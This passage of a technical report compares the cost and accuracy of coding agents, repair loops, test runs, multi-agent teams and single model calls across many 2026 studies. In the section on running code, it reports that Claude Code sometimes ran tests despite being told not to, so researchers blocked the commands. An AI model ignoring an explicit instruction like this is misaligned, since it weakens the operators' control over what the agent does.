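Verma found no measurable difference between showing the model the test output and just telling it that the program was wrong. Models that saw their failed program wrote nearly the same one again in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% when they started afresh. Seeing the failed program hurt the weakest model most, and at 7 billion parameters there was no statistically significant difference from starting afresh, presumably because a stronger model's failed attempt is a better place to start.

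Somewhat larger models had a similar problem when they could edit only part of the program. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) used tests to find the most suspicious lines in 177 failed programs and had models of 26 to 32 billion parameters rewrite only those lines. These edits worked in 4.4% of attempts, while fresh solutions worked in 10.1%. Nearly half of the edits reproduced the original lines exactly. Each edit used about 22 output tokens, compared with 371 for a fresh solution, but sixteen edits per program fixed fewer programs (6.8%) than one fresh solution did.

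Results for more capable models favour repair, though its cost is less certain. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave each model a first attempt and up to four repairs on the 164 Python exercises in HumanEval, and compared this with five independent samples. Repair solved more exercises with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), the same number with Qwen3 32B, and fewer with Llama 3.1 8B. The samples used deliberate randomness and the repairs did not, so feedback was not the only difference.

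Arimbur also reports that, with Llama 3.3 70B, repair used fewer tokens than repeated sampling, 112,000 compared with 231,000. The larger figure appears to cover all five samples for every problem, even those that the first sample solved. A team would stop at the first answer that passed. If the model's first sample succeeded as often as its first attempt in the repair runs, this would take at most 276 samples in total, or about 78,000 tokens, which is fewer than repair used.

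On this evidence, a small model should start over after a failure, while a strong model should probably repair its work if it has real test results, as the Terminal-Bench runs did.

### What happens when an agent can't run the code

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 public records of bug-fixing agents working on SWE-bench and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. The averages ranged from 2 for mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 to nearly 19 for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.

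They then ran a controlled experiment on 200 bugs, 100 from SWE-bench Lite and 100 from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent kept its harness and model, but in one condition the project's dependencies were missing and the prompt told the agent not to run tests. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open model.

| Agent and benchmark | Resolve rate without running code | Resolve rate with running code | Tokens saved by not running |
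|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% | 13% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% |

The two commercial agents lost an average of 1.25 points when they didn't run code, which is not statistically significant. Claude Code also took about half as long without tests, while Codex's time hardly changed. Of the 600 pairs of agent and bug, 547 ended the same way with and without running code. Of the rest, 29 succeeded only with running code and 24 only without it.

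Each row covers only 100 bugs, so the experiment can't rule out a loss of several points. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the instruction, so Lin and colleagues repeated its Verified runs with the test commands blocked, and it solved 63% instead of 67%. The bugs are also public, so the models may have seen the fixes in training, and a model that has partly memorized a fix has little need to test it. Lin and colleagues argue against memorization because the patches from the two conditions were rarely identical, but a model can use a memorized fix without copying it word for word.

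A drop of a few points in the resolve rate matters if reviewing each patch is expensive. Suppose that not running code cuts the cost of the hypothetical agent run by 56%, from $0.86 to $0.38. If the resolve rate falls by 1.25 points, the agent that can't run code stays cheaper per solved bug until a review costs about $26. If it falls by 4 points, the break-even is about $7.50, so a team that pays $10 for each review would spend less per solved bug by letting the agent run its tests.

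*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) found much the same when looking only at tests that agents write for themselves. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the bugs and wrote new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them for 97.6%. Other differences between the models could explain this gap, so the team also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of bugs solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not significant for any model, but the amount of computing used changed a lot for three of the four.

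Tests helped little partly because the agents wrote or chose them. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, each agent failed to fix some bugs in both conditions. The agent's own checks had passed at least once on 81% of these bugs for Claude Code and on all of them for Codex. An agent that misreads a bug report will probably write a test with the same misreading. Human-written tests can also be too weak. Of the 488 failed programs in Jha's experiment, 212 passed every test that a user would have had.

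### AgentForge's test-and-debug loop

*AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) attributes much more to running code. The system divides a bug fix among five roles, all filled by GPT-4o. A Planner reads related code and lists the steps, a Coder writes the patch, a Tester writes tests, a Debugger revises the patch up to three times if the tests fail, and a Critic gives a verdict. AgentForge solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Lite, while a single call to GPT-4o solved 14.0%. The team then tested the system on 100 of the bugs, removing one role at a time.

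| Setup | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| All five roles | 42% |
| No Critic | 38% |
| No Debugger | 31% |
| No Tester | 28% |
| No Planner | 19% |
| Single call | 14% |

Kumar and colleagues call the Tester and Debugger loop the main source of the gain, although removing the Planner caused the largest drop. The Debugger acts only when a test fails, so removing the Tester disables the whole loop, and doing so lowered the result by about 14 points. Removing the Planner lowered it by 23 points, but the team says this reduces the system to one unstructured coding step, so the test loop was probably lost as well. If so, planning and the code the Planner fetched account for about 9 points, and the loop is still the larger source of the gain. With only 100 bugs, though, all of these differences are imprecise, and the Critic's 4 points could be due to chance.

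The ablation also has no equal-budget control. At the paper's token counts and prices, AgentForge costs about $0.085 per bug and the single call about $0.031. (The paper's reported totals are higher, $0.1445 and $0.054, and don't match those prices, but the ratio is almost the same.) Three independent single calls, which cost about as much as AgentForge, would solve 36% with a perfect checker, not far below AgentForge's 40%. Real calls would do worse, but without an equal-budget control, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra attempts.

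If checking is free, AgentForge and the single call cost almost the same per solved bug, at $0.21 and $0.22. Once each check costs anything, AgentForge is clearly cheaper.

### When execution is worth its tokens

For short functions that already have tests, the cheapest step is to put the tests in the first prompt. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran one code-writing tool with and without the tests in that prompt. One round of repair raised the number of completed tasks almost tenfold when the tests were missing, but added only 4.6% when they were included. Most of the apparent gain from running the code came from information that the programmer could have supplied at the start.

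Repair should also stop early. Kiecker and colleagues found that the first three or four repairs brought most of the gain across six setups for writing code, writing tests and translating code. After that, switching models may be a better use of money than trying again with the same one. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* that models' failures only partly overlap. In their first experiment, however, using the best model for writing and the best for debugging solved only one or two more of the 164 problems than a vote among three models.

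Running code helps most when the output shows what the mistake is. In Arimbur's experiments on HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors and 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of the cases where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Compiling is therefore a good use of tokens, particularly in languages such as C++, where agents did much better than a fixed pipeline in the OmniCode tests.

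For an ordinary bug in a Python project with a clear report, a team can turn off repeated test runs in a harness like Claude Code and run the project's own tests once on the finished patch. In Codex, turning them off saves too little to matter. A small model may do best with one test run. OpenCode solved 14% of the Lite bugs and 17% of the Verified ones when limited to one run per bug, compared with 6% and 14% with no limit, because without the limit long test output filled its context window.

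Running code is worth paying for when the task depends on results that only a run can produce, as large builds do. Lin and colleagues name performance work and some security analysis as likely exceptions to their result, but their experiment covers neither. The Terminal-Bench results also suggest that running code is worth the cost, but only for tasks with reliable tests. A team without a reliable test will probably gain more from writing one that reproduces the bug than from paying for five attempts.

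## Are agents worth it for small, self-contained tasks?

A task is self-contained if everything the model needs fits in the prompt and the model can return a short answer that a person or program can check. Writing one Python function from a description is a typical example. An agent helps less here because there are no files to search for, and a program can run the tests and call the model again if the answer fails.

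Some tasks look self-contained but depend on the rest of the project. A model can read a single C function and judge whether it has a security hole, but the right answer may depend on whether the code that calls the function checks the input first. A README file is short, but writing a good one takes knowledge of the whole project.

### Five small tasks, from one call to four agents

The broadest comparison is in *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026), which tested four setups on five tasks. The simplest was a single call. The second put one model inside an agent framework, which handles its prompts and tracks its state. The third paired two agents, usually one to draft an answer and one to review it. The last used four agents with separate roles. For vulnerability detection, these were a researcher who alleges a flaw, the code's author who responds, a moderator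 who sums up and a board that decides.

The six models were open-weight and had between 4 and 20 billion parameters. Each prompt came in two versions, one with three worked examples and one without. The team did 1,840 runs on a workstation and two servers, although the largest model ran on only one server.

| Task | Items | Single call | Range across the four setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short Python function | 164 exercises | 96.8% | 94.2–96.8% |
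| Name the design flaw in a piece of Java code, if any | 385 snippets | 42.8% | 40.0–42.8% |
| Decide whether a C or C++ function is vulnerable | 386 functions | 49.7% | 35.6–55.4% |
| Turn a log message into a template | 385 messages | 34.5% | 26.1–34.5% |
| Decide whether a series of log messages is abnormal | 385 series | 7.5% | 5.5–7.5% |

The scores for writing functions and parsing logs measure the share of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are faulty with the share of faulty items the model flags.

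The single call had the highest average on four tasks, and the four agents had the highest on vulnerability detection. The four agents used 6.36 times as much energy as the single call and took 6.07 times as long, about three hours for an average run instead of 30 minutes. The worst case was parsing logs on the workstation, where the time rose from about five minutes to nearly 14 hours.

Astekin and colleagues also drew a Pareto frontier for each task on each machine. The frontiers contained 66 combinations of model, prompt and setup. Of these, 36 used a single call, 23 used one agent, six used two agents and one used four.

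### How much the accuracy scores can show

The single call led on four tasks, but none of those leads is statistically significant. The setup made a significant difference on vulnerability detection, but only because the pair of agents did worse than the other three setups. The four agents' 5.7-point lead over the single call could be chance (p = 0.339). The safest reading is that a single call, one agent and four agents were about equally accurate, but four agents cost far more.

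Several of the scores are also too close to the top or bottom of the scale to show much. Half of the functions in the vulnerability test are vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 score of 67%, higher than any setup's average. Only about 3% of the log series are abnormal, and flagging every series would score about 6%, roughly what the models achieved. On these two tasks, the small models could barely tell good items from bad ones, and adding more of the same model didn't change that. The gain on vulnerability detection is therefore weak evidence for using several agents to triage security alerts.

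The Python exercises have the opposite problem, because the single call already scores 97% and an agent has almost no room to improve on it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports the same problem in a test of Claude Opus 5 at five levels of reasoning effort. The scores were identical at every level, but on one of the two tasks the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. An easy test can reveal a difference in cost, but it provides little evidence about whether the more expensive method would help on harder work.

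The study also has limits that probably put the larger setups at a disadvantage. The models had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, which a long function and several agents' comments could fill. The multi-agent setups were also more likely to stray from the answer format the scoring program expected, and some of those answers may have been correct apart from the format.

The agents had no tools for running code or searching a project, and Astekin and colleagues leave tool use for later research. In effect, the study tests whether several models discussing an answer do better than one model giving it. It can't show what a tool-using agent would add, or whether much stronger commercial models would behave the same way.

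Energy use is also only a rough guide to cost. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the four agents add about ten cents of electricity to an average run, so a team with its own machines would care more about the extra two and a half hours. A team that pays a provider by the token would see a different cost ratio.

### Better prompts instead of more steps

Changing the prompt had the largest effect in the study. Adding three worked examples raised the average score on log parsing from 3.4% to 54.3%, while the best and worst setups differed by 8.4 points. The examples also cut energy use by 24 to 41%.

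The reason is the required form of the answer. Log parsing replaces the variable parts of a message with placeholders, so "Deleted file 4471 after 12 seconds" might become "Deleted file <\*> after <\*> seconds". An answer counts only if it matches the expected template exactly. Even without examples, the models' templates were on average about 85% similar to the correct ones by a measure of shared word order. The models mostly interpreted the messages correctly but lacked information about the exact form of the template, which a second agent with the same instructions would also lack.

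Examples don't always help. On the Python exercises, they lowered the score from 97.3% to 92.7%, perhaps because the description and function heading already show what the answer should look like. A team can cheaply check whether examples help by running the same 50 items with and without them.

Written guidance can also reduce the tokens and time that agents use. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) measures the effect of an AGENTS.md file, which contains project instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts. With the file, the agents wrote 20% fewer output tokens on average and finished 20% sooner. Median input tokens hardly changed, so much of the saving in tokens came from a few runs that used very large numbers of them.

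A longer prompt is not always better. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that asking for several approaches to a problem made agents deliberate much more without succeeding more often. The useful additions seem to be facts the model lacks, such as the required format or the command that runs the tests.

### Writing unit tests

Repeated calls work unusually well for writing unit tests, which check one small part of a program. A team that asks for five sets of tests can keep the useful tests from all of them, whereas it would have to work out which of five bug fixes is right.

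*Testuary* (Kammler and Sobania, 2026) presents a system that sends a model the same request for tests 25 times for each source file. An ordinary program removes the tests that fail, merges the rest and drops any that add nothing. One agent then fills gaps in coverage (the share of the code that the tests run), and another raises the mutation score (the share of small deliberate errors in the code that the tests catch).

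They tried this on 45 Python files of 170 to 5,701 lines, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, and compared it with CoverUp, an existing test-writing agent.

| Method | Tokens per file | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call (average of 25) | about 58,000 | 89.9% | 70.4% |
| CoverUp | 1.59 million | 87.6% | 68.2% |
| 25 calls, merged | 1.46 million | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| Merged calls, then the coverage agent | 1.97 million | 99.9% | 83.2% |
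| Both agents | 6.11 million | 99.9% | 98.6% |

On average, a single call did about as well as CoverUp and used about 1/27 of the tokens. Merging the output of 25 calls did clearly better than CoverUp and used slightly fewer tokens. Most of the gain came from the first five calls, which would use about 290,000 tokens.

Repeated calls probably could not have matched the agent loop. Their gains were flattening out near 83%, and the last agent added another 15 points because it had feedback on exactly which deliberate errors the tests had missed. It used two-thirds of all the tokens, but its share of the bill would be smaller because most of those were input, some of it at the cached price. The extra 15 points might be worth paying for in a payment system, but five merged calls are probably enough for an internal script.

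For every method in the table, the system deletes tests that fail on the existing code, including those that fail because the code has a bug. The remaining tests can catch bugs introduced by future changes, but they provide little evidence that the current code is correct.

Loops had a larger advantage in older results. *The Rise of Agentic Testing* (2026) reports that tests written in one pass by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, covered 72.8% of program statements, while a system of three agents that revised the tests about five times reached 94.9%. Part of that gap may have come from the weakness of the model, since DeepSeek V4 Pro covered an average of 94.1% of lines in a single call, although on different code.

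A short fixed pipeline did best in a master's thesis by Agha and Miqdad (2026), *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests for 30 programming puzzles, three times each, in three setups.

| Setup | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that retries after failures | 81.1% | $0.083 | $0.10 |
| Roles in a fixed order | 92.2% | $0.089 | $0.10 |
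| A supervisor directing other agents | 54.4% | $0.308 | $0.57 |

The fixed order succeeded ten more times in 90 attempts than the lone agent, for about half a cent more per attempt. That lead is uncertain because there were only 30 puzzles, but Agha and Miqdad's reading of the logs suggests a cause. In six of the 22 cases they examined, the lone agent wrote tests that expected the wrong result. They found no such case in the fixed order, where one role analysed the puzzle before another wrote the tests. The supervisor setup did badly because the supervisor often failed to pass one agent's reasoning to the next, so extra roles can also do harm. The thesis includes no test of a single LLM call, since the lone agent typically took three turns.

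Putting more work into one call can also save enough money to use a better model. *EvoOtter* (2026) generates tests that reproduce a reported bug. Asking for eight tests in one prompt instead of using eight prompts cut the cost of writing them from $0.95 to $0.20 per bug, with slightly worse results. With one prompt, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 produced a valid test for 75.3% of bugs at $0.88 per bug, compared with 65.9% at $1.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with separate prompts.

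High scores for agents can also reflect the number of tests they write. According to *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), coding agents' tests catch more deliberately introduced errors than human-written ones, but Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many tests as the human developers. Its tests covered 2.2 lines of code each, compared with 8.5 for human-written tests and 11.6 for Codex's. The cost per attempt doesn't include maintaining all of those tests.

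### READMEs and other documentation

Saleh, Tesfay and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Agentic Complexity in README.md Generation*, had GPT-5.1 write README files for 180 GitHub projects. Their "single agent" is what this report calls a fixed pipeline. A program runs a set list of searches over the code and puts the results in one prompt, and the model writes the whole file. The multi-agent system has separate agents to profile the project, plan the sections, write them, check them against the code and join them.

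The pipeline took 40 seconds and 7,840 tokens per README, while the multi-agent system took 78 seconds and 56,242 tokens. Their READMEs scored about the same on wording shared with the originals (0.201 and 0.196), but a README can share many words with the original and still lack installation instructions.

The multi-agent system's READMEs were more complete than the pipeline's when the researchers checked 20 of the projects by hand against a list of 12 recommended sections. The multi-agent system covered 70% of the list, the pipeline 49% and the original, human-written files 67%. A language model judge using the same list gave the pipeline 7.25 out of 10, the multi-agent system 7.55 and the originals 7.36, so the missing sections lowered the pipeline's score only slightly.

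The multi-agent system with a human-written plan produced the best READMEs, scoring 8.60. It also used the most tokens of any method, 79,196, and took a person's time to write the plan. Saleh and colleagues did not give the same plan to the one-prompt pipeline. That would have been the most useful comparison, because the pipeline's main fault was leaving sections out, and a list of required sections is easy to add to a prompt.

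The extra tokens add little cost for a file that a team writes once. Even if every token cost $10 per million, GPT-5's price for output, the multi-agent README would cost $0.56 and the pipeline's $0.08. Five minutes of an engineer's time to add a missing section costs about $5.

The evidence leans towards agents for documenting a whole codebase, which is a less self-contained task. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) tests documentation by asking a model to rebuild the code from it. The model succeeded 29.2% of the time with documentation from an agent called RepoAgent, 20.9% with documentation from plain prompting, and 13.1% with no documentation. Two other agent systems in the paper cost about two cents per document with GPT-5-mini, so an agent is an easy choice at that price.

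### Migrating code

Code migration, such as moving a project to a new build system, often involves the same small change in hundreds of places, so making each change self-contained can be worth programmers' time. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes a tool for Python packages with about 4,300 lines of ordinary code and only 230 lines that deal with the model. The model does the migration, repairs it if a check fails and writes the description of the change. Ordinary code prepares each request so that the model has a single, well-specified change to make. One kind of build file had a format regular enough that the tool needed no model.

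Prompting without that preparation gives uneven results. *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet to move tests from one testing framework to another. On the Ansible project, 99.4% of the attempts worked. On redis-py, which had a similar number of simple migrations, none of the simple migrations worked. This gap suggests that the prompt lacked some information about the project. Both models also had trouble with fixtures and mocks, the shared setup code and stand-in objects that tests rely on. An agent that could run one migrated test and read the error might find the missing information, which the programmer could then add to the prompt for all the other tests.

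### When a few cents matter

At the invented prices used earlier, a small task with a 2,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer costs about $0.02 in a single call and about $0.13 in a five-step run of the invented agent. If the call succeeds 90% of the time and the agent 95%, the cost formula gives the agent a lower cost per solved item once a check costs more than about $1.90, or two minutes of an engineer's time. If the two succeed equally often, the agent costs more per solved item regardless of the cost of a check.

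If a person is going to read each result anyway, even a small gain in accuracy justifies paying for a short agent run. But small tasks often come in huge numbers, and either a program checks the answers or nobody does. For a million log messages, the 11-cent difference in cost per message adds up to about $107,000, and a team would do far better to spend an afternoon improving the prompt.

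## Do several agents do better than one?

Several agents usually do about as well as one good agent, or slightly better, but cost several times as much. On the small tasks that Astekin and colleagues tested, four agents were no more accurate than a single call. Larger tasks give agents more code to read and more work to divide, but most of the measured gains are still small. Extra agents help most when there is a reason to keep their records separate, such as preventing the agent that writes a fix from seeing the tests that will be used to check it.

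### What a second agent adds and what it costs

A second agent starts with an empty context, so clutter from a long run doesn't distract it. It can work at the same time as the first agent, and it can check the first agent's work without having read the reasoning behind it. The drawbacks are that it has to reread much of the same code, the agents have to exchange messages, and one agent can build on another's mistake.

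Separate records can even save money. Suppose three agents split the invented 30-step run into 10 steps each, and each starts with 10,000 tokens. Together they read 570,000 input tokens instead of 1.17 million, and the cost falls from $0.86 to $0.73. But if the second and third agents each need three more steps to rediscover what the first one learned, the cost rises to $0.88.

Kumar and colleagues, who built AgentForge, give a formula for how errors add up. If n agents work in a chain and agent i fails with probability pᵢ, the chain succeeds with probability

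(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Five agents that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 59% of the time. To match the hypothetical single agent's 70%, each of the five would need to succeed 93% of the time. This calculation assumes that no agent catches an earlier mistake, so it is too pessimistic for a system that runs tests. Still, of the 30 AgentForge failures that Kumar and colleagues examined, 12 came from looking in the wrong place in the code, often because the planning agent missed a file that also needed changes.

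If all the agents use the same model, a team may not be necessary. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) shows that one model can play every role in turn within a single conversation. The harness adds each role's instructions at the end of the conversation, so the cache stays valid. In tests on coding, maths and other tasks, mainly with GPT-4o-mini, this matched the accuracy of separate agents at lower cost. The argument depends on every role seeing the whole history, so it doesn't cover agents that a programmer keeps apart on purpose. It also doesn't cover teams of different models, which can't share a cache.

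### Seven frameworks on three kinds of task

Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*, ran seven general-purpose agent frameworks on one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The frameworks wrote programs from 1,200 short descriptions, looked for flaws in 115 vulnerable smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and tried to fix the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The score for writing programs runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies measures of how complete the program is, whether it runs, and how well it matches the description.

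| Framework | Design | Software score | Flaws found | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrchestra | Several agents | 0.36 | 44% | 3% | $370 |
| OWL | Several agents | 0.36 | 57% | 10% | $25 |
| SE-Agent, third round | One agent | 0.15 | 73% | 54% | $208 for three rounds |
| Trae | One agent | 0.40 | 62% | 51% | $66 |
| GPTswarm | One agent | 0.45 | 78% | 5% | $16 |
| OpenHands | One agent | 0.47 | 59% | 49% | $115 |
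| SWE-agent | One agent | 0.39 | 76% | 53% | $73 |

The two multi-agent frameworks, AgentOrchestra and OWL, did poorly at fixing bugs, but the number of agents is probably not the main reason. Both lacked a tool for writing patches in the right format, as did GPTswarm, which used only one agent and did just as badly. Finding flaws is a fairer comparison because it needs no patch, and AgentOrchestra and OWL had the lowest scores there as well. AgentOrchestra wrote the most complete programs, but only about 55% of them ran, while all of OpenHands's did. AgentOrchestra's planning agent used about two-thirds of the framework's tokens.

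OpenHands used the most tokens but did not cost the most. It read about 2.1 billion input tokens over the three tasks, four times as many as AgentOrchestra, yet Yin and colleagues put its cost at less than a third of AgentOrchestra's. They attribute this to caching, which lowered the price of input from $0.56 to $0.07 per million tokens. Their figure for OpenHands is probably too low. They report $40 for its software development runs, but at the prices they list, those tokens would cost about $140 even if all the input came from the cache. That would raise OpenHands' total to about $215, still well below AgentOrchestra's $370.

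### What ChatDev spends on code review

ChatDev is a multi-agent system that imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester. In *Tokenomics* (2026), Salim, Latendresse and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 on 30 tasks, from a Fibonacci number generator to a chess game, and counted the tokens used in each stage. Code review, in which the reviewer and the programmer pass the code back and forth, took 59.4% of the tokens on average. Writing the first version took 8.6% and design 2.4%. The agents ran the testing stage in only 12 of the 30 tasks.

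Input made up 53.9% of all tokens, which Salim and colleagues describe as a "communication tax" on agents that keep resending context to each other. But GPT-5's output costs eight times as much per token as its input, so input accounts for only about an eighth of the bill, even without caching. The rest goes on the agents' output, including their reasoning.

Salim and colleagues counted tokens but did not test the programs, so their study doesn't show whether the review made them better. Running ChatDev with and without the review stage and testing the results would answer the question. The evidence from other systems is not encouraging. In AgentForge, the reviewing role added only four fixes in 100 bugs, which could be chance.

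Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, tested whether a team of agents writes better review comments than one agent. They compared a single call with Hydra Reviewer, which has 18 agents that each check one aspect of a code change, such as naming, performance or security. The single call's prompt combined all 18 sets of instructions. They also compared one agent that had several specialised checking tools with a team whose agents had one tool each. All four setups used GPT-4o-mini on 328 changes to Java code, and other model calls judged the comments.

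| Setup | Tokens per change | Fully accurate comments | Comments that ask for a useful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 agents (Hydra Reviewer) | 47,222 | 48.6% | 89.3% |
| Single call | 1,610 | 55.8% | 94.7% |
| Team with tools | 35,031 | 74.9% | 79.6% |
| One agent with the same tools | 3,667 | 63.6% | 97.8% |

The single call did better than the 18 agents and used about 1/29 of the tokens. The team with tools wrote more comments that were fully accurate than the single agent did, which was the study's only clear advantage for using several agents. That lead disappears if partly accurate comments also count (85.9% for the team, 89.3% for the single agent). GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a model's judgment of a comment is weaker evidence than a developer acting on the comment.

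### Weak and strong baselines

AgentForge's team of agents resolved 40.0% of SWE-bench Lite, against 14.0% for its "single-agent" baseline, and cost 2.7 times as much. But that baseline was one call to GPT-4o with no tools. Kumar and colleagues also ran a GPT-4o agent that could read files, write code and run tests for up to ten steps, and it resolved only 12.0%. Better-designed systems did more with GPT-4o on the same benchmark, including the agent Moatless (24.7%) and the fixed pipeline Agentless (32.0%). AgentForge beat Agentless by 8 points and cost less per bug, which is good evidence for dividing the work into stages. It is weaker evidence for using several agents, because each role in AgentForge is a model call in a set place in the sequence, much like a step in a fixed pipeline.

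*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a literature review, concludes that teams of agents outperform single models, but some of the studies it cites compare agents that have tools with a single model that has none. Such comparisons make teams look better than they are, and the tools may explain much of the gain.

The gap between several agents and one is smaller when the single agent is a stronger baseline. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares one agent with a pair, one planning and the other carrying out the plan, on 729 tasks in business software such as ServiceNow and GitLab. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the single agent completed 72.7% of the tasks at $0.56 each, and the pair completed 74.8% at $0.80. With Claude Opus 4.6, they completed nearly the same share (78.7% and 78.8%), but the pair cost $1.41 per task and the single agent $1.22.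 If the Sonnet pair's 2-point lead is real, the cost formula makes the pair cheaper per completed task only when a check costs more than about $7.75. The multi-agent version of *DrugCoding* (2026), a programming agent for drug discovery, scored half a point higher on average than the single-agent version and did better with four of seven model configurations.

### Parallel agents on whole programs

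Building a whole program should suit a team better than fixing a bug, because there is enough work to divide. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested this in Codex, where a main agent can start subagents that work in the same folder. They drew 30 random tasks each from NL2Repo, where the agent writes a Python library from a specification, and ProgramBench, where it rebuilds an existing program and can run the original to compare results. An added one-sentence instruction let the main agent delegate, and it usually started between seven and ten subagents. The scores are the share of hidden tests passed.

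| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

The subagents added between 1 and 5 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. These gains are uncertain because two runs of the same setup on one task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from a single task. Subagents shortened the average NL2Repo run from 27 minutes to 19, but ProgramBench runs with the same model took as long as they did without subagents. Using a cheaper model for the subagents cost more than a single agent and lowered the score on both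 benchmarks.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks, partly because a single agent stopped checking its work too soon. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost. A one-sentence instruction to start by studying the original program raised a single agent's average score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. Much of that gain came from a few tasks, and the median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked longer before stopping, the gain from subagents shrank to 2.8 points and the instruction no longer helped.

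Teams also broke code in ways that single agents didn't. In runs that Lyu and colleagues extended for hours, 2 of 30 multi-agent runs ended with a program that would not build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs. While building a Solidity compiler, the main agent added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern that occurs in every import line. It never noticed the mistake because its 27 later checks all used one-line programs. While building a Lua interpreter, subagents wrote the standard libraries, and two of the libraries needed access to a part of the core that no agent had built. Because of that gap, the team failed 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

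### Designs that gain from separation

Using separate agents helps when one agent's knowledge would bias another's work, or when a long record of earlier work is no longer useful. It helps much less when agents using the same model divide a task by job title and pass each other everything they have read.

iCAT-agent, a bug-fixing system from Chen and colleagues, is the clearest recent example of a system that benefits from keeping its agents separate. One agent writes the fix while another writes tests that reproduce the bug. The testing agent never sees the fixing agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to write tests that merely confirm the fix. The fixing agent is told whether its patch passed but never sees the tests, so it can't tailor the patch to them. A third agent explores the code first, but only when the bug report leaves out something important, such as the name of the faulty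 file.

On SWE-bench Verified, iCAT-agent solved more bugs than the single agent mini-SWE-agent for one or two cents more per bug. With GPT-5-mini, it solved 64.6% at $0.07, against 56.2% at $0.05. With MiniMax M2.5, it solved 79.4% at $0.08, against 75.8% at $0.07, a lead small enough to be random variation between runs. If these scores are accurate, iCAT-agent is cheaper per solved bug with either model once checking each attempted fix costs more than about 14 cents.

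On the harder SWE-bench Pro, iCAT-agent beat Claude Code at a little over half the cost. The Claude Code setup was also a team with the same three roles, but a central agent coordinated them and collected their reports. Chen and colleagues attribute the better result to keeping the agents separate, although the two systems also had different tools. No cost is available for a single agent with the same model on this benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show whether a team is better value than one agent.

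An extra agent is wasted if it gathers information that the others already have. When Chen and colleagues forced the exploring agent to run on 120 bugs with clear reports, the cost rose by 18% on one benchmark and 24% on the other, but the system did not fix any more bugs than before.

A single agent can get some of the benefit of a separate record by starting a new session. Lyu and colleagues took the code from single-agent runs that had slowed down and either resumed the old conversation or started an empty one on the same code. The new sessions improved the code faster over the first hour in all six comparisons. At equal cost, a new team of agents starting from the same code did no better than the chain of new sessions.

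*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding harnesses, recommends using one agent unless a task has a broad exploration phase in which parallel searches clearly beat sequential ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running the current single agent and the proposed team on the same tasks, and confirming that the extra agents ran. That check matters because models don't always delegate. In Claude Code, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 were allowed to start subagents on two hard tasks but started none.

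## When does the severity of an item justify an agent?

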